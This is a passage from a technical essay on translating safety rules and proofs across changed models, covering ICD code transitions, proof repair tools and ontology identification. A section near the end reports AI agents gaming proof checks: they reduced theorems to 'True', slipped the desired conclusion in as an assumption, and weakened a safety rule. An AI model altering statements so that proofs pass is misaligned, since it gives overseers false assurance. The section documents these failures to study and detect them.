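A serious specification would contain many more axioms than these examples do, and the extra axioms would catch some of these errors. An axiom that a heater raises the temperature but leaves the gas concentration unchanged would rule out the swap. For the badge readers, the engineer could add an axiom that the room is occupied whenever a person is inside. If the new model represents people separately from badges, the check would then return a visitor without a badge as a counterexample. If it doesn't represent people at all, "person" has no translation, and the check visibly fails.

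The added axiom moves the problem to the word "person", which also needs a designation. This is still progress, because people recognise a person more reliably than they judge whether a room is "occupied" in some unstated sense. However, the more claims an old theory contains, the more often a real discovery will contradict it, and someone has to review each failure.

Test cases are easier to check than conservativity. A program only has to evaluate the translated rule in a particular state, which is usually easy even when conservativity is undecidable. But a test rules out only the translations that fail it. The sum rule and the harm rule give the same answers for the usual gas mix, so tests with that mix cannot distinguish them.

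A solver can find states that do separate them, such as 25 ppm of each gas. Once the toxicologist and the site's managers decide whether people may work in that air, the engineer can record their answer as a new axiom for later translations to preserve.

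## Checking a translation on real cases: from ICD-9 to ICD-10

A solver can test a translated rule on any state an engineer describes, but only real cases can show whether people and instruments apply the new terms as the translation assumes. Health systems have long experience of this, because they write many rules in diagnosis codes and have to translate them when the codes change. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization has revised about once a decade. Insurers use the codes to decide what to pay for, researchers to select patients, and public health agencies to track the spread of a disease.

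The United States adopted ICD-10 in two steps. Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019) cover both in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*. Statisticians began using it for causes of death in 1999. Hospitals and clinics followed on 1 October 2015, when they switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the US versions of the ninth and tenth revisions. The hospital change came with detailed official translation tables. For death statistics, the government coded the same deaths under both revisions and compared the results.

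### How the diagnosis codes changed

ICD-9-CM had about 14,500 diagnosis codes and ICD-10-CM has about 70,000, according to *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), a guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics. Most of the growth came from splits. For example, ICD-9-CM had separate codes for stress fractures of a few bones, such as the pelvis, and a single code for stress fractures of every other bone. That shared code alone doesn't identify which bone broke. ICD-10-CM has codes for all the likely sites.

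ICD-10-CM also merged some codes. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for a first tuberculosis infection, which differed only in how a laboratory had confirmed it. ICD-10-CM has one, because its designers no longer considered the method of confirmation essential.

ICD-10-CM divides other categories by different criteria. ICD-9-CM classified spotting in pregnancy by whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10-CM classifies it by trimester. Neither fact determines the other, so the problem is the same as with motion and badges in the storage room. The classification of open wounds changed in a similar way. A "complicated" open wound in ICD-9-CM could be one with delayed healing, delayed treatment, a foreign body or an infection. ICD-10-CM distinguishes cuts from punctures and wounds with a foreign body from those without, and coders record any infection separately.

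NCHS says this work is meant to reflect current medical knowledge and make the level of detail more consistent. According to *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, the new codes also describe outpatient and preventive visits more accurately and leave more room for additions.

### The General Equivalence Mappings

The official translation tables are the General Equivalence Mappings, or GEMs. The forward table lists possible ICD-10-CM translations for every ICD-9-CM code, and the backward table lists possible ICD-9-CM translations for every ICD-10-CM code. The two tables work like the halves of a bilingual dictionary, so reversing one does not produce the other.

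Each row contains a source code, a target code and five digits. The first three digits are flags, where 1 means yes. They record whether the match is only approximate, whether there is no match, and whether the translation needs a combination of codes. The last two digits sort the parts of a combination. These examples come from NCHS and from CMS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, published by the agency that runs Medicare:

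| Source code | Translation | Digits | How to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576.2, obstruction of bile duct | K83.1, obstruction of bile duct | 00000 | Equivalent |
| 599.72, microscopic traces of blood in urine | R31.1, R31.21 or R31.29, three varieties of the same finding | 10000 for each | Approximate; choose one |
| R65.21, severe sepsis with septic shock | 995.92, severe sepsis, and 785.52, septic shock | 10111 and 10112 | Approximate; use both together |
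| Z67.40, type O blood, Rh positive | None | 11000 | No acceptable translation |

The approximate flag is on for most entries, but it does not show whether the translation is broader or narrower than the original code. One ICD-10-CM code for a particular kind of fracture at the lower end of the right radius has a broader translation, which covers that fracture in either arm. The code for tuberculous meningitis has a narrower translation, because ICD-9-CM also specified the laboratory examination. A safety engineer needs to know whether a replacement is an over-approximation or an under-approximation, and would have to work this out from the definitions because both entries have the same flag.

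The flag does help expose silent redefinitions. Both classifications have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", yet CMS marks the match as approximate. The ICD-10-CM code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, which had its own code in ICD-9-CM. The meaning of an "other" category depends on which conditions have their own codes, so it can change without anyone editing its title. The meaning of a variable called `other_gas` could change in the same way.

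The GEMs list plausible options, from which each user has to derive a mapping for a particular purpose, so NCHS insists that "GEMs are not crosswalks". For example, G92, toxic encephalopathy (a brain disease caused by poisoning), has three possible translations into ICD-9-CM. As with an ambiguous link in SNOMED CT, the choice matters only if a rule, such as an insurer's payment rule, treats the possible translations differently.

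NCHS suggests that a researcher studying toxic encephalitis could map G92 to 323.72. But in NCHS's own list, 323.72 is toxic myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, and toxic encephalitis is 323.71. The suggested code is probably a misprint. Software that checked only whether codes are valid would accept it, since both codes exist.

Some entries were also chosen for convenience. In obstetrics, CMS could have justified pairing every episode of care with every trimester, but that would have produced an unmanageable number of options, so it adopted simplifying rules. One rule is that "unspecified episode of care" and "unspecified trimester" translate only to each other, although CMS acknowledges that they don't mean the same thing.

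### One injury translated and translated back

Suppose a surgeon treats a cut to the artery of a patient's right kidney. Translating the diagnosis into ICD-9-CM and back gives:

1. S35.411A, laceration of right renal artery, initial encounter
2. 902.41, injury to renal artery
3. S35.403A, unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery, initial encounter

The translation into ICD-9-CM drops the type of injury and the side because the old code cannot record either, and the translation back cannot restore them. Under CMS's policy, if the old code lacks a detail and the new classification has a code that leaves the detail open, the table gives only that code. This avoids adding unsupported detail to an old patient record, since nobody can tell from 902.41 which kidney was hurt.

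The same choice can be dangerous in a rule. Suppose a hospital's software calls a vascular surgeon whenever a patient's record contains 902.41. If a programmer updates the rule with the forward table, the rule will respond only to S35.403A. The record of the patient with the cut artery will contain S35.411A, so the software won't call the surgeon.

Researchers measure such losses with recall, the share of correct items that a translation returns, and precision, the share of returned items that are correct. CMS's examples include five ICD-10-CM codes for an injured renal artery: unspecified injuries on the right, the left or an unknown side, and lacerations on the right or the left. The forward translation returns only one of the five, the code for an unknown side, and no incorrect codes, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. Recall measured over patients could be much lower, because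 a conscientious coder will seldom leave the side unspecified.

To convert rules, NCHS recommends "reverse lookup", which means searching the backward table for every new code that translates to the old one. For 902.41, this finds the laceration codes for both sides. Here, the backward table is the interpretation map.

Reverse lookup fails where the backward table omits an option. The new code for type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar, E10.65, translates to an old code for diabetes "not stated as uncontrolled". CMS included only the closest match, so it left out 250.03, the old code for uncontrolled type 1 diabetes. If a clinic had an alert for 250.03, reverse lookup would leave E10.65 out of the new alert. To miss as little as possible, an engineer should collect the codes from both tables and then ask a clinician to look at the neighbouring ones.

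### How tangled the mappings are

In *The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (2013), Andrew Boyd and colleagues measured how common such problems might be. They treated the official mappings as a network, with diagnoses as points and translations as arrows, and sorted the connections into five patterns: one code matches one code, a code splits, codes merge, a code has no match, or the mapping is "convoluted". In a convoluted mapping, several old and new codes share translations that do not lead back to the original code.

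*Study*, a news summary in Becker's ASC Review, gives the main results. Convoluted mappings involved 36% of codes overall, 5% in haematology (diseases of the blood), and 60% in obstetrics and injuries. One would expect a high figure for obstetrics after the change from episodes of care to trimesters. Boyd and colleagues also examined one state's emergency department bills under Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, and linked 27% of costs to diagnoses with convoluted mappings.

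These figures measure how much translation work needs attention, not how many decisions are wrong. A rule that covers a whole group of tangled codes still works, but a rule can break even after a neat split if a programmer keeps only one of the parts. The difference between 36% of codes and 27% of costs is also a reason to check which codes people use, although a rarely used code may matter most for safety.

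Boyd (2015) extended the work to translating the new codes back to the old ones, using both 2014 tables. Analysts need this direction to compare patients before and after the change. UIC Today's *As diagnosis codes change, data lost in translation* reports that translating in this direction is not simple either.

### Testing a translated case definition on patients

A list of codes can look right and still select the wrong patients. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* therefore tested its translation on hospital records. A phecode is a group of diagnosis codes for one condition, such as type 2 diabetes. The existing phecodes used ICD-9-CM, and the paper introduced a new set built from ICD-10-CM.

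The researchers selected 357,728 patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. They compared two periods, January 2014 to June 2015 and January 2016 to June 2017, skipping the months around the changeover. For each period, they identified which patients had high blood pressure, high blood lipids, type 1 diabetes or type 2 diabetes. These diseases last for years, so most patients who have one in the first period should still have it in the second. For contrast, the researchers added intestinal infection, which people get over.

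This design takes little work because nobody has to code anything twice, but it compares different visits. A patient with diabetes may be missing from the second window because the translation is faulty, or because the patient came in about a broken wrist and the doctor did not mention diabetes. The method also works only for conditions that persist, which rules out poisonings and most of the sudden events that safety rules are about.

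Measuring recall also requires a correct list to compare against, and reference lists have gaps. *Phecoder* (January 2026) describes a search tool that ranks diagnosis codes by how closely their descriptions resemble a condition's name. The researchers tested it against a reference set of phecodes, but they also asked clinicians to review the suggestions for six neurological and psychiatric conditions, to find relevant codes that the reference set had missed. If a tool finds such a code, a simple comparison with the reference set counts a correct answer as an error.

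### Double coding 1.85 million deaths

Double coding avoids the problem of different visits, because coders classify the same cases under both schemes. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports double coding of 1996 deaths in the United States. The statistics office had already coded these deaths under ICD-9, and the researchers processed the certificates again under ICD-10, mostly by software. They had both codes for 1,852,671 of 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%, in time for the report.

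Each death counts towards one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it. A doctor writes the chain on the death certificate, and coding rules determine which entry to count. For each cause *i*, the comparability ratio is the number of deaths under the new scheme divided by the number under the old one:

*C*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ,ICD-10 / *D*ᵢ,ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means that the total stayed the same.

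| Cause | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 71,804 | 49,954 | 0.6957 | Coders more often choose the disease that led to it |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts |
| Falls | 6,152 | 5,173 | 0.8409 | An unexplained fracture no longer counts as a fall |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 17,051 | 14,539 | 0.8527 | The certificate has to make clear that a motor vehicle was involved |
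| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | Very few deaths moved |

The pneumonia result shows that a translation table can miss a change in how codes are assigned. The two revisions have matching groups of codes for pneumonia, so a table would pair them and an engineer comparing the titles would see nothing wrong, but the rule for choosing the underlying cause had changed. If a certificate lists pneumonia together with a disease that obviously led to it, coders select that disease, and ICD-10 applies this rule to many more diseases than ICD-9 did. Deaths therefore moved from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes. In Jackson's terms, this was a change in the procedure for recognising what the same words denote.

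ICD-10 broadened the category of Alzheimer's disease. ICD-9 had required a definite diagnosis, and coders put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. About 95% of the deaths added to Alzheimer's disease came from presenile dementia. When researchers classified the same year's deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9, Alzheimer's disease rose from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth place.

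### Correcting a break in a time series

The ratio lets an analyst compare years on either side of a change. In 1998, the last year of ICD-9, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The preliminary figure for 1999 was 63,686, an apparent fall of 30.7%. The combined ratio for influenza and pneumonia is 0.6982, so the 1998 figure in ICD-10 terms is

91,871 × 0.6982 ≈ 64,144

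The corrected fall is 0.7%. Without double coding, officials might have credited a vaccine or a mild winter with saving 28,000 lives.

A safety rule with a threshold needs the same correction. If a health department investigated whenever weekly deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed 1,000 under ICD-9, the equivalent threshold under ICD-10 would be about 698. An unchanged rule would still run, but it would trigger far too rarely.

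Ratios can go out of date quickly, however. Between 1996 and 1998, yearly deaths from presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose much less. ICD-10 combines nearly all the deaths from both causes, so Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease would be at least 1.69 on 1998 data, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 on 1999 data. Doctors had begun to write different things on death certificates, though neither classification had changed in those years. The limits for two gases in the storage room likewise depended on the mix at the time.

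The mix also varies between groups of people, so CDC, the US public health agency, warns that a national ratio may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex.

The ratios also depend on local coding decisions. Under ICD-10, coders could not assume that a crash on a road involved a motor vehicle. US officials decided that a road or highway was enough evidence of one, which changed the ratio for motor vehicle accidents from 0.8527 to 0.9754. A country with a different convention would need its own ratio. The same issue will arise with ICD-11, which took effect in 2022 and which countries are adopting at different times. Every country can use the same mapping from ICD-10 to ICD-11, but its effect on the statistics will depend on how each country's doctors and coders work.

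### Errors that cancel

A comparability ratio compares totals, so deaths that enter a category can mask those that leave it. Anderson and colleagues warn about this, and their tables include enough data to show how much it can matter.

Among infants, 117 deaths were due to diseases of the urinary and reproductive organs under ICD-9, and 117 under ICD-10. The ratio is exactly 1, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.0567. When the two totals are equal, the usual formula makes the standard error about √*m* / *D*, where *D* is the total and *m* is the number of deaths that moved in or out. Solving for *m* gives

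*m* ≈ (0.0567 × 117)² ≈ 44

So 22 of the 117 deaths, nearly a fifth, left the category and 22 others replaced them, leaving the total unchanged. For kidney cancer, with 9,521 deaths under each revision, the same calculation gives about 220 moves in each direction. Anencephaly, a fatal malformation of the brain, had 299 deaths under both revisions and a standard error of zero, so no deaths moved.

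For a safety rule, comparing case by case is better. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, describe a fuller file of the 1996 deaths that makes this possible. Of its 2,318,212 records, 2,296,922 have codes from both revisions. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* uses the same number of double-coded deaths to estimate sensitivity and specificity, treating the ICD-9 category as correct. Sensitivity, the share of deaths in an ICD-9 category that are also in the corresponding ICD-10 category, ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, so for at least one cause nearly three quarters of the deaths moved to a different category.

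Specificity is the share of deaths outside a category that the other revision also leaves outside. It was above 0.98 for every cause, but for a cause with 1,000 deaths, a specificity of 0.98 would still allow about 46,000 wrong additions, which is 2% of the roughly 2.3 million other deaths. The real errors were probably far fewer for most rare causes, but a high specificity doesn't show that on its own.

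Such errors can distort research. Suppose most workers exposed to a chemical died before 1999 and most unexposed workers died afterwards. A change in coding could then make the chemical look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Double coding the storage room

An engineer could use the same method before replacing the motion detector with badge readers. Both devices would run side by side, and software would record what each reported in every ten-minute interval. Suppose 1,000 intervals give these counts:

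| | Badge in room | No badge in room |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 180 | 20 |
| No motion | 20 | 780 |

Each device reports the room as occupied in 200 intervals, so the comparability ratio is 1. But the badge rule would stop enforcing the gas limit in 20 of the 200 intervals (10%) in which the motion rule enforced it. If those 20 intervals were visits by people without badges, the change is unacceptable, regardless of the counts in the other cells.

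The table measures agreement between two devices, either of which may be wrong. Someone has to find out, perhaps from camera footage, what was happening in the 40 intervals where they disagreed, because a badge detected without motion might be on a shelf or belong to a worker sitting still. The engineer should also review a sample of the other 960, because both devices miss a visitor who has no badge and sits still, and that interval is then counted among the 780 that look empty.

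A translation is harder to check on rare events. If *n* independent cases show no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Twenty cases without a disagreement are compatible with a rate as high as about 14%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower that limit to one in a thousand. No site should have that many gas leaks, so the engineer would have to stage drills, which only approximate real leaks.

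The rare cases are also the most likely to be missing. The coding software used by Anderson and colleagues routinely rejected certificates that mentioned rare causes, deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, complications of surgery or harmful effects of drugs, so people had to code them. Staff had coded only 13,703 of more than 450,000 rejected certificates by the time of the report. The researchers generally gave no ratio if either revision had fewer than 20 deaths from a cause, or if their file included less than half of the deaths from that cause. The published ratios therefore provide almost no coverage of medical accidents, although they cover ordinary illnesses well.

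Double coding also depends on having kept enough detail. Coders could classify the 1996 deaths again because the office still had what doctors had written, which they could not have done from the ICD-9 codes alone. Miniño and Anderson report that 21,290 records have no ICD-10 codes, some because the original input files were lost and others because nobody had added later corrections to those files. For the storage room, this is a reason to keep raw sensor data and footage, not just a log of "occupied" entries.

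A comparison also tests the coding software. The ratio for bacterial blood infections in newborns was 0.9144, mainly because of programming errors, and Anderson and colleagues expected this category to increase once programmers fixed the errors. An engineer who had used that ratio to correct a rule would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

Finally, people change their behaviour once a new scheme has consequences. Nothing depends on the badges during the trial, but after the switch the fans will run whenever a badge is in the room, and staff who like fresh air may start leaving one on the shelf. Others may stop lending badges to visitors because the security office now checks the records. A trial before the switch cannot measure these changes, so the site should keep the motion detector running for some months afterwards and count the disagreements again.

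## Re-proving safety in the revised model

Even if a translated rule passes every check, the site still has to show that its controller obeys the rule. The old proof is about the old model, so a verifier checking it in the new one stops at the first mention of `gas`. Starting again can take a lot of work. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the proofs about seL4, a verified operating system kernel, run to more than a million lines and took over 20 person-years.

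Engineers usually write proofs of this size in a proof assistant such as Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle or Lean, which checks every step. Much of an old proof may be reusable after the variables change, depending on how the new variables relate to the old ones.

### Turning two cases into a yes-or-no field

Ringer and colleagues built Pumpkin Pi, a Coq tool that repairs proofs after a data type changes. It works across an equivalence, a pair of functions that convert between the old and new types and undo each other. In one of their examples, a type with two cases becomes a type with one case containing a true-or-false field.

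The storage room's fan could change in the same way. Suppose the old model has a type `Fan` with the cases `on` and `off`, and the controller chooses the next setting like this:

`next(on, gas) = on`

`next(off, gas) = on if gas > 50, otherwise off`

The theorem is that whenever gas is above 50 ppm, the next setting is `on`. The proof has two cases. If the fan is on, the first line gives `on`, and if it is off, the second line does. A revision then replaces both cases with `fan(running)`, where `running` is yes or no. The repair has four steps:

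1. The engineer pairs `on` with `fan(yes)` and `off` with `fan(no)`, and supplies a matching rule for splitting a proof into cases. Ringer and colleagues call this information a configuration.
2. The tool finds each place where the old definitions and proofs construct a `Fan` or split into cases.
3. It substitutes the new counterparts.
4. It simplifies the result and suggests a new proof script, which the engineer may have to adjust.

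The repaired definition is

`next(fan(yes), gas) = fan(yes)`

`next(fan(no), gas) = fan(yes) if gas > 50, otherwise fan(no)`

The new proof has the same two cases and does not use the old type, so the engineer can delete that type. Converting every new value back to an old one would also work, but the engineer would then have to keep the old type in the model.

If the engineer mistakenly pairs `on` with `fan(no)`, the pairing is still an equivalence, so the tool produces a valid proof that the next setting is `fan(no)` above 50 ppm. If the hardware interprets `running` literally, the fan stops when gas builds up. Ringer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of configuration depends on what the engineer intends.

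Their case studies had mixed results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists become lists of a fixed length | Hours of work on proofs that had taken days of struggle by hand |
| Unnamed groups of values become named records, at the company Galois | Time to learn the tool, then savings |
| Two cases become a true-or-false field | Minutes saved on a small set of proofs |
| Two cases swap places in a small programming language | No difference, because the old scripts would have worked |
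| A new case joins the language | No time saved, and inefficient repaired functions |
| Numbers change from unary to binary | About as long as repair by hand |

### Which changes have an equivalence

Plante, Paul and colleagues (2026) proved in *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* that a configuration amounts to an isomorphism of algebras. Roughly, both types must have matching ways to build values, and a one-to-one map between the types must preserve them. Unary and binary numbers qualify because you can build either kind from zero by repeatedly adding one. The theory doesn't require univalence, an axiom that is inconsistent with Lean's logic, so developers could build a similar tool for Lean. It also provides a basis for repairing proofs about infinite streams of data, which no existing tool can do. Such proofs matter for rules that begin with "always".

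The split of `gas` is not an equivalence, because many pairs of concentrations have the same sum. An engineer can fix this by adding the concentration of gas B to the old type, since a total together with the part of it that is gas B corresponds to exactly one pair. Old proofs about the total don't use the extra number, so they remain valid if the facts they used about the total are still true.

Merging the north and south zones into an average is harder. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023) extended repair to quotient types, in which different values can count as equal. If all pairs of readings with the same average count as equal, the resulting type is equivalent to the type of averages. But every predicate on that type must have the same truth value for equal pairs. "Both zones are at most 50" doesn't, so a proof about it has no counterpart in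 the new model.

Redefining `occupied` is more dangerous. Motion and badges indicate facts that are not equivalent. But because both variables are true-or-false, their *types* are equivalent, and a repair tool could turn every proof about motion into a valid proof about badges.

### Transfer from a relation

Isabelle's Transfer package, released in 2013, needs only a relation between the old and new values. Huffman and Kunčar, in *Lifting and Transfer*, illustrate it with integers and natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Each natural number is related to the equal integer, and negative integers are related to nothing. The user supplies rules about which operations match. For example, adding related numbers gives related results, and "for every natural number" matches "for every integer that is at least 0". From such rules, the package proves that these two statements are equivalent:

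- for every natural number *n*, *n* < *n* + 1;
- for every integer *x* ≥ 0, *x* < *x* + 1.

Some rules have side conditions. "Equals" matches "equals" only if no value has two partners. "For every" matches an unrestricted "for every" only if each value has at least one partner, which is why the example has to exclude negative integers. When the package can't prove an equivalence, it can sometimes prove an implication instead. For example, a theorem about all integers implies the corresponding theorem about natural numbers.

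In the storage room, the relation would match each old reading with every pair of concentrations that adds up to it. The limit of 50 would then apply to the sum. "The reading has not changed" doesn't translate to "neither concentration has changed", because the mix can change while the sum stays the same. The engineer would have to supply a rule that compares sums, but no rule could match motion with badges.

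Transfer keeps both types in the development, so Ringer and colleagues consider it unsuitable for repair as it stands. Keeping both may be tolerable for a safety specification, since an auditor could still read the old theorem beside the new one, but somebody has to maintain the old vocabulary.

*Structure Transfer* (Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea to other representations, including diagrams. Its calculus uses schemas, each recording that some information is preserved when the representation changes. In the main example, the calculus turns "A is contained in B, and B is disjoint from C" into a drawing of three circles, from which a reader can see that A and C are disjoint. The calculus works with any stated relation and may give a partial result when knowledge is missing. Its guarantee depends on the schemas being right, so a false schema about badges would lead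 to a false translation.

### A true rule whose old proof fails

A proof can also fail because it relied on a fact that the new model drops. Suppose the storage room's fan always runs. In the old model, it removes half the gas each minute, and leaks then add at most 20 ppm. If the level is at most 50 ppm now, a minute later it is at most 50/2 + 20 = 45 ppm. Since the room starts with clean air, the level never exceeds 50 ppm. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step is called an invariant, and in the old model the 50 ppm limit was itself an invariant.

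Chemists then find that the fan removes half of gas A but only a fifth of gas B, which is heavier and collects near the floor. Leaks add at most 18 ppm of A and 2 ppm of B each minute. The translated rule is

`gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`

The old proof relied on the fan halving the total, which it no longer does. The new limit is also not an invariant. A room with 50 ppm of B and no A satisfies it, but a minute later the room could contain 42 ppm of B and 18 ppm of A, a total of 60 ppm.

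The rule is still true, because a room that starts with clean air never reaches that state. To prove this, the engineer needs a stronger invariant:

`gas_A ≤ 36 and gas_B ≤ 10`

Clean air satisfies the invariant that gas A is at most 36 and gas B is at most 10. If the invariant holds now, then after another minute gas A is at most 36/2 + 18 = 36 and gas B is at most 10 × 0.8 + 2 = 10, so it still holds. The total is therefore at most 46. Substituting new terms into the old proof could not have produced this invariant, because the old proof had no separate limit on gas B.

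A proof can fail because the rule is false or because the invariant is too weak. Simulating the worst leak from clean air can help distinguish the two. In that simulation, the weighted sum in the harm rule, `gas_A + 5 × gas_B ≤ 70`, reaches about 72 after six minutes, so no invariant can prove the rule and the site needs a better fan. An engineer might instead assume `gas_B ≤ 10` without proving it. The sum rule would then have a valid proof, but the proof wouldn't apply once gas B rose above 10.

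A similar problem arose in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector (software that reclaims memory a program no longer needs). CertiGC sorts objects by age and usually collects the young ones first. Its original proof assumed that no old object points to a younger one. That stopped being true when the developers allowed programs to change existing objects, and the collector could then have missed a young object that only an old one pointed to.

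*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes the repair. The collector now keeps a list of pointers from old objects to younger ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed a new invariant, that every such pointer is on the list. Wang accepted it after considering what the collector was supposed to do. The final theorem still has its original conclusion, that collection preserves everything the program can reach.

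The work took 59 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts over twelve days. Rocq accepted the main theorem on the eighth day. Two days later, an audit found the old assumption still among the conditions in the collector's specification. If it had stayed, the verified specification would have excluded the programs the change was meant to support.

### Cheap proofs and altered statements

In April 2025, *APE-Bench* described tools for maintaining proofs as largely heuristic, with complex changes still needing a lot of manual work. Large repairs now take much less human work because of AI agents. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports moving CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, from Rocq to Lean. Many agents working in parallel under one expert completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations in about six weeks, whereas the first verified version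 of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The two figures are not directly comparable because the agents had finished proofs to work from, but re-proving after a change of vocabulary also starts from finished proofs.

Reviewing and repairing definitions and theorem statements took about 59% of the recorded language-model usage, more than proving the theorems did. The first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the software had still built without errors. Another theorem had lost two of its assumptions. The agents found a counterexample to it, which showed that they needed to correct the statement rather than keep searching for a proof.

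An agent can also change the statement while repairing its proof. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave a language model twelve broken Isabelle proofs and ran five workflows three times on each. Of the 180 runs, 138 produced valid repairs. Isabelle accepted six more in which the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone, in one case by adding the desired conclusion as an assumption. A separate program caught all six by comparing the protected text byte for byte. When the model could edit only the proof body, it made no such changes and succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 31 of 36 in the corresponding workflow with access to the whole file. The only task that no workflow solved was about whether a property survives renaming.

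In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, the same group (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) found that small edits had added up in a safety model of two connected water tanks. They compared an early outline of the tanks' controller with a later version, written with ChatGPT's help, that Isabelle accepted in full. Of the 100 original declarations, 16 had changed. Some changes were necessary, such as defining a term that the outline had left open. But the original safety rule required the water to stay below capacity, and the new one also allowed it to reach capacity. The later version also assumed three of the four requirements that the main theorem was supposed to prove.

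An authorised change of vocabulary requires changing the statement, so its text can't be frozen. The new statement then needs human review, and that review can go out of date if a definition used by the statement is edited. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Lean of a function that moves a number into a given range. Rewriting the function changes its result only when the range's lower limit is above its upper limit, and every proof in the file still compiles. ProofPatch stores a fingerprint of each reviewed statement and the definitions behind it, so after this edit it sends six of seven earlier reviews back to the reviewers. Two of the affected theorems don't mention the function by name.

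This need not create much extra work. Across 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews, or about 1%. Reviewers can also lock a statement, and in 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through.

In the storage room, the ventilation rule would go back for review if someone edited a formal definition of `occupied` or the plain-language description stored with the rule, which has its own fingerprint. But if a technician connects the badge reader to the old input and nobody edits the text, every fingerprint stays the same and the old review still counts as valid.

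## Translating into a model whose variables were learned

The engineer who split `gas` into two variables knew that the old reading was their sum. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a learned model. An AI system that trains on a room's cameras and sensors may represent the room with thousands of numbers, and no person decided what any of them means. Before trying to translate a safety rule into such a model, somebody has to find an interpretation map or show that none exists.

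### A goal stated in carbon atoms

Researchers in AI alignment call this task ontology identification. Their usual thought experiment is a machine that has to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, because diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their world model has a basic type of object for each element, with type 6 for carbon, and the goal counts the objects of type 6 that are bonded to four others. The machine then learns a more accurate model, which describes nuclei and quantum fields and has no objects of type 6, so the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

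The obvious fix is to count nuclei with six protons instead. A program would then have to find the nuclei in the new model, and a learned model may store them in any format. The new definition also raises the question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, which the old model could not express. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The answer depends on what people want diamonds for.

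The programmers could instead forbid any model in which the world isn't made of atoms. The machine would then look for the simplest atomic explanation of its quantum experiments, which might be that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics. In that case, it would try to make diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer. Restricting the machine to atomic models therefore doesn't keep its goal tied to real diamonds.

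Such a change is more likely to come from the need to save computation than from new physics. A machine with limited computing power would not track every atom, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about nuclei.

### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for the moment when a new model leaves an agent's goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a way to compute a map between two models from their behaviour alone.

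His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next state from each current state. A matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

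The interpretation map *φ* can express uncertainty because it turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of *U* over the old states, weighted by the probabilities *φ* assigns to them. De Blanc also needs a map from old states to new ones, which he writes *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

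He chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other, an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, a program can:

1. translate the current new state into old states with *φ*;
2. apply the action in the old model;
3. translate the result back with *φ*⁻¹.

The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and both models should predict similar observations.

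De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

This is zero if the two are equal, and large if *q* gives a low probability to something that *p* makes likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

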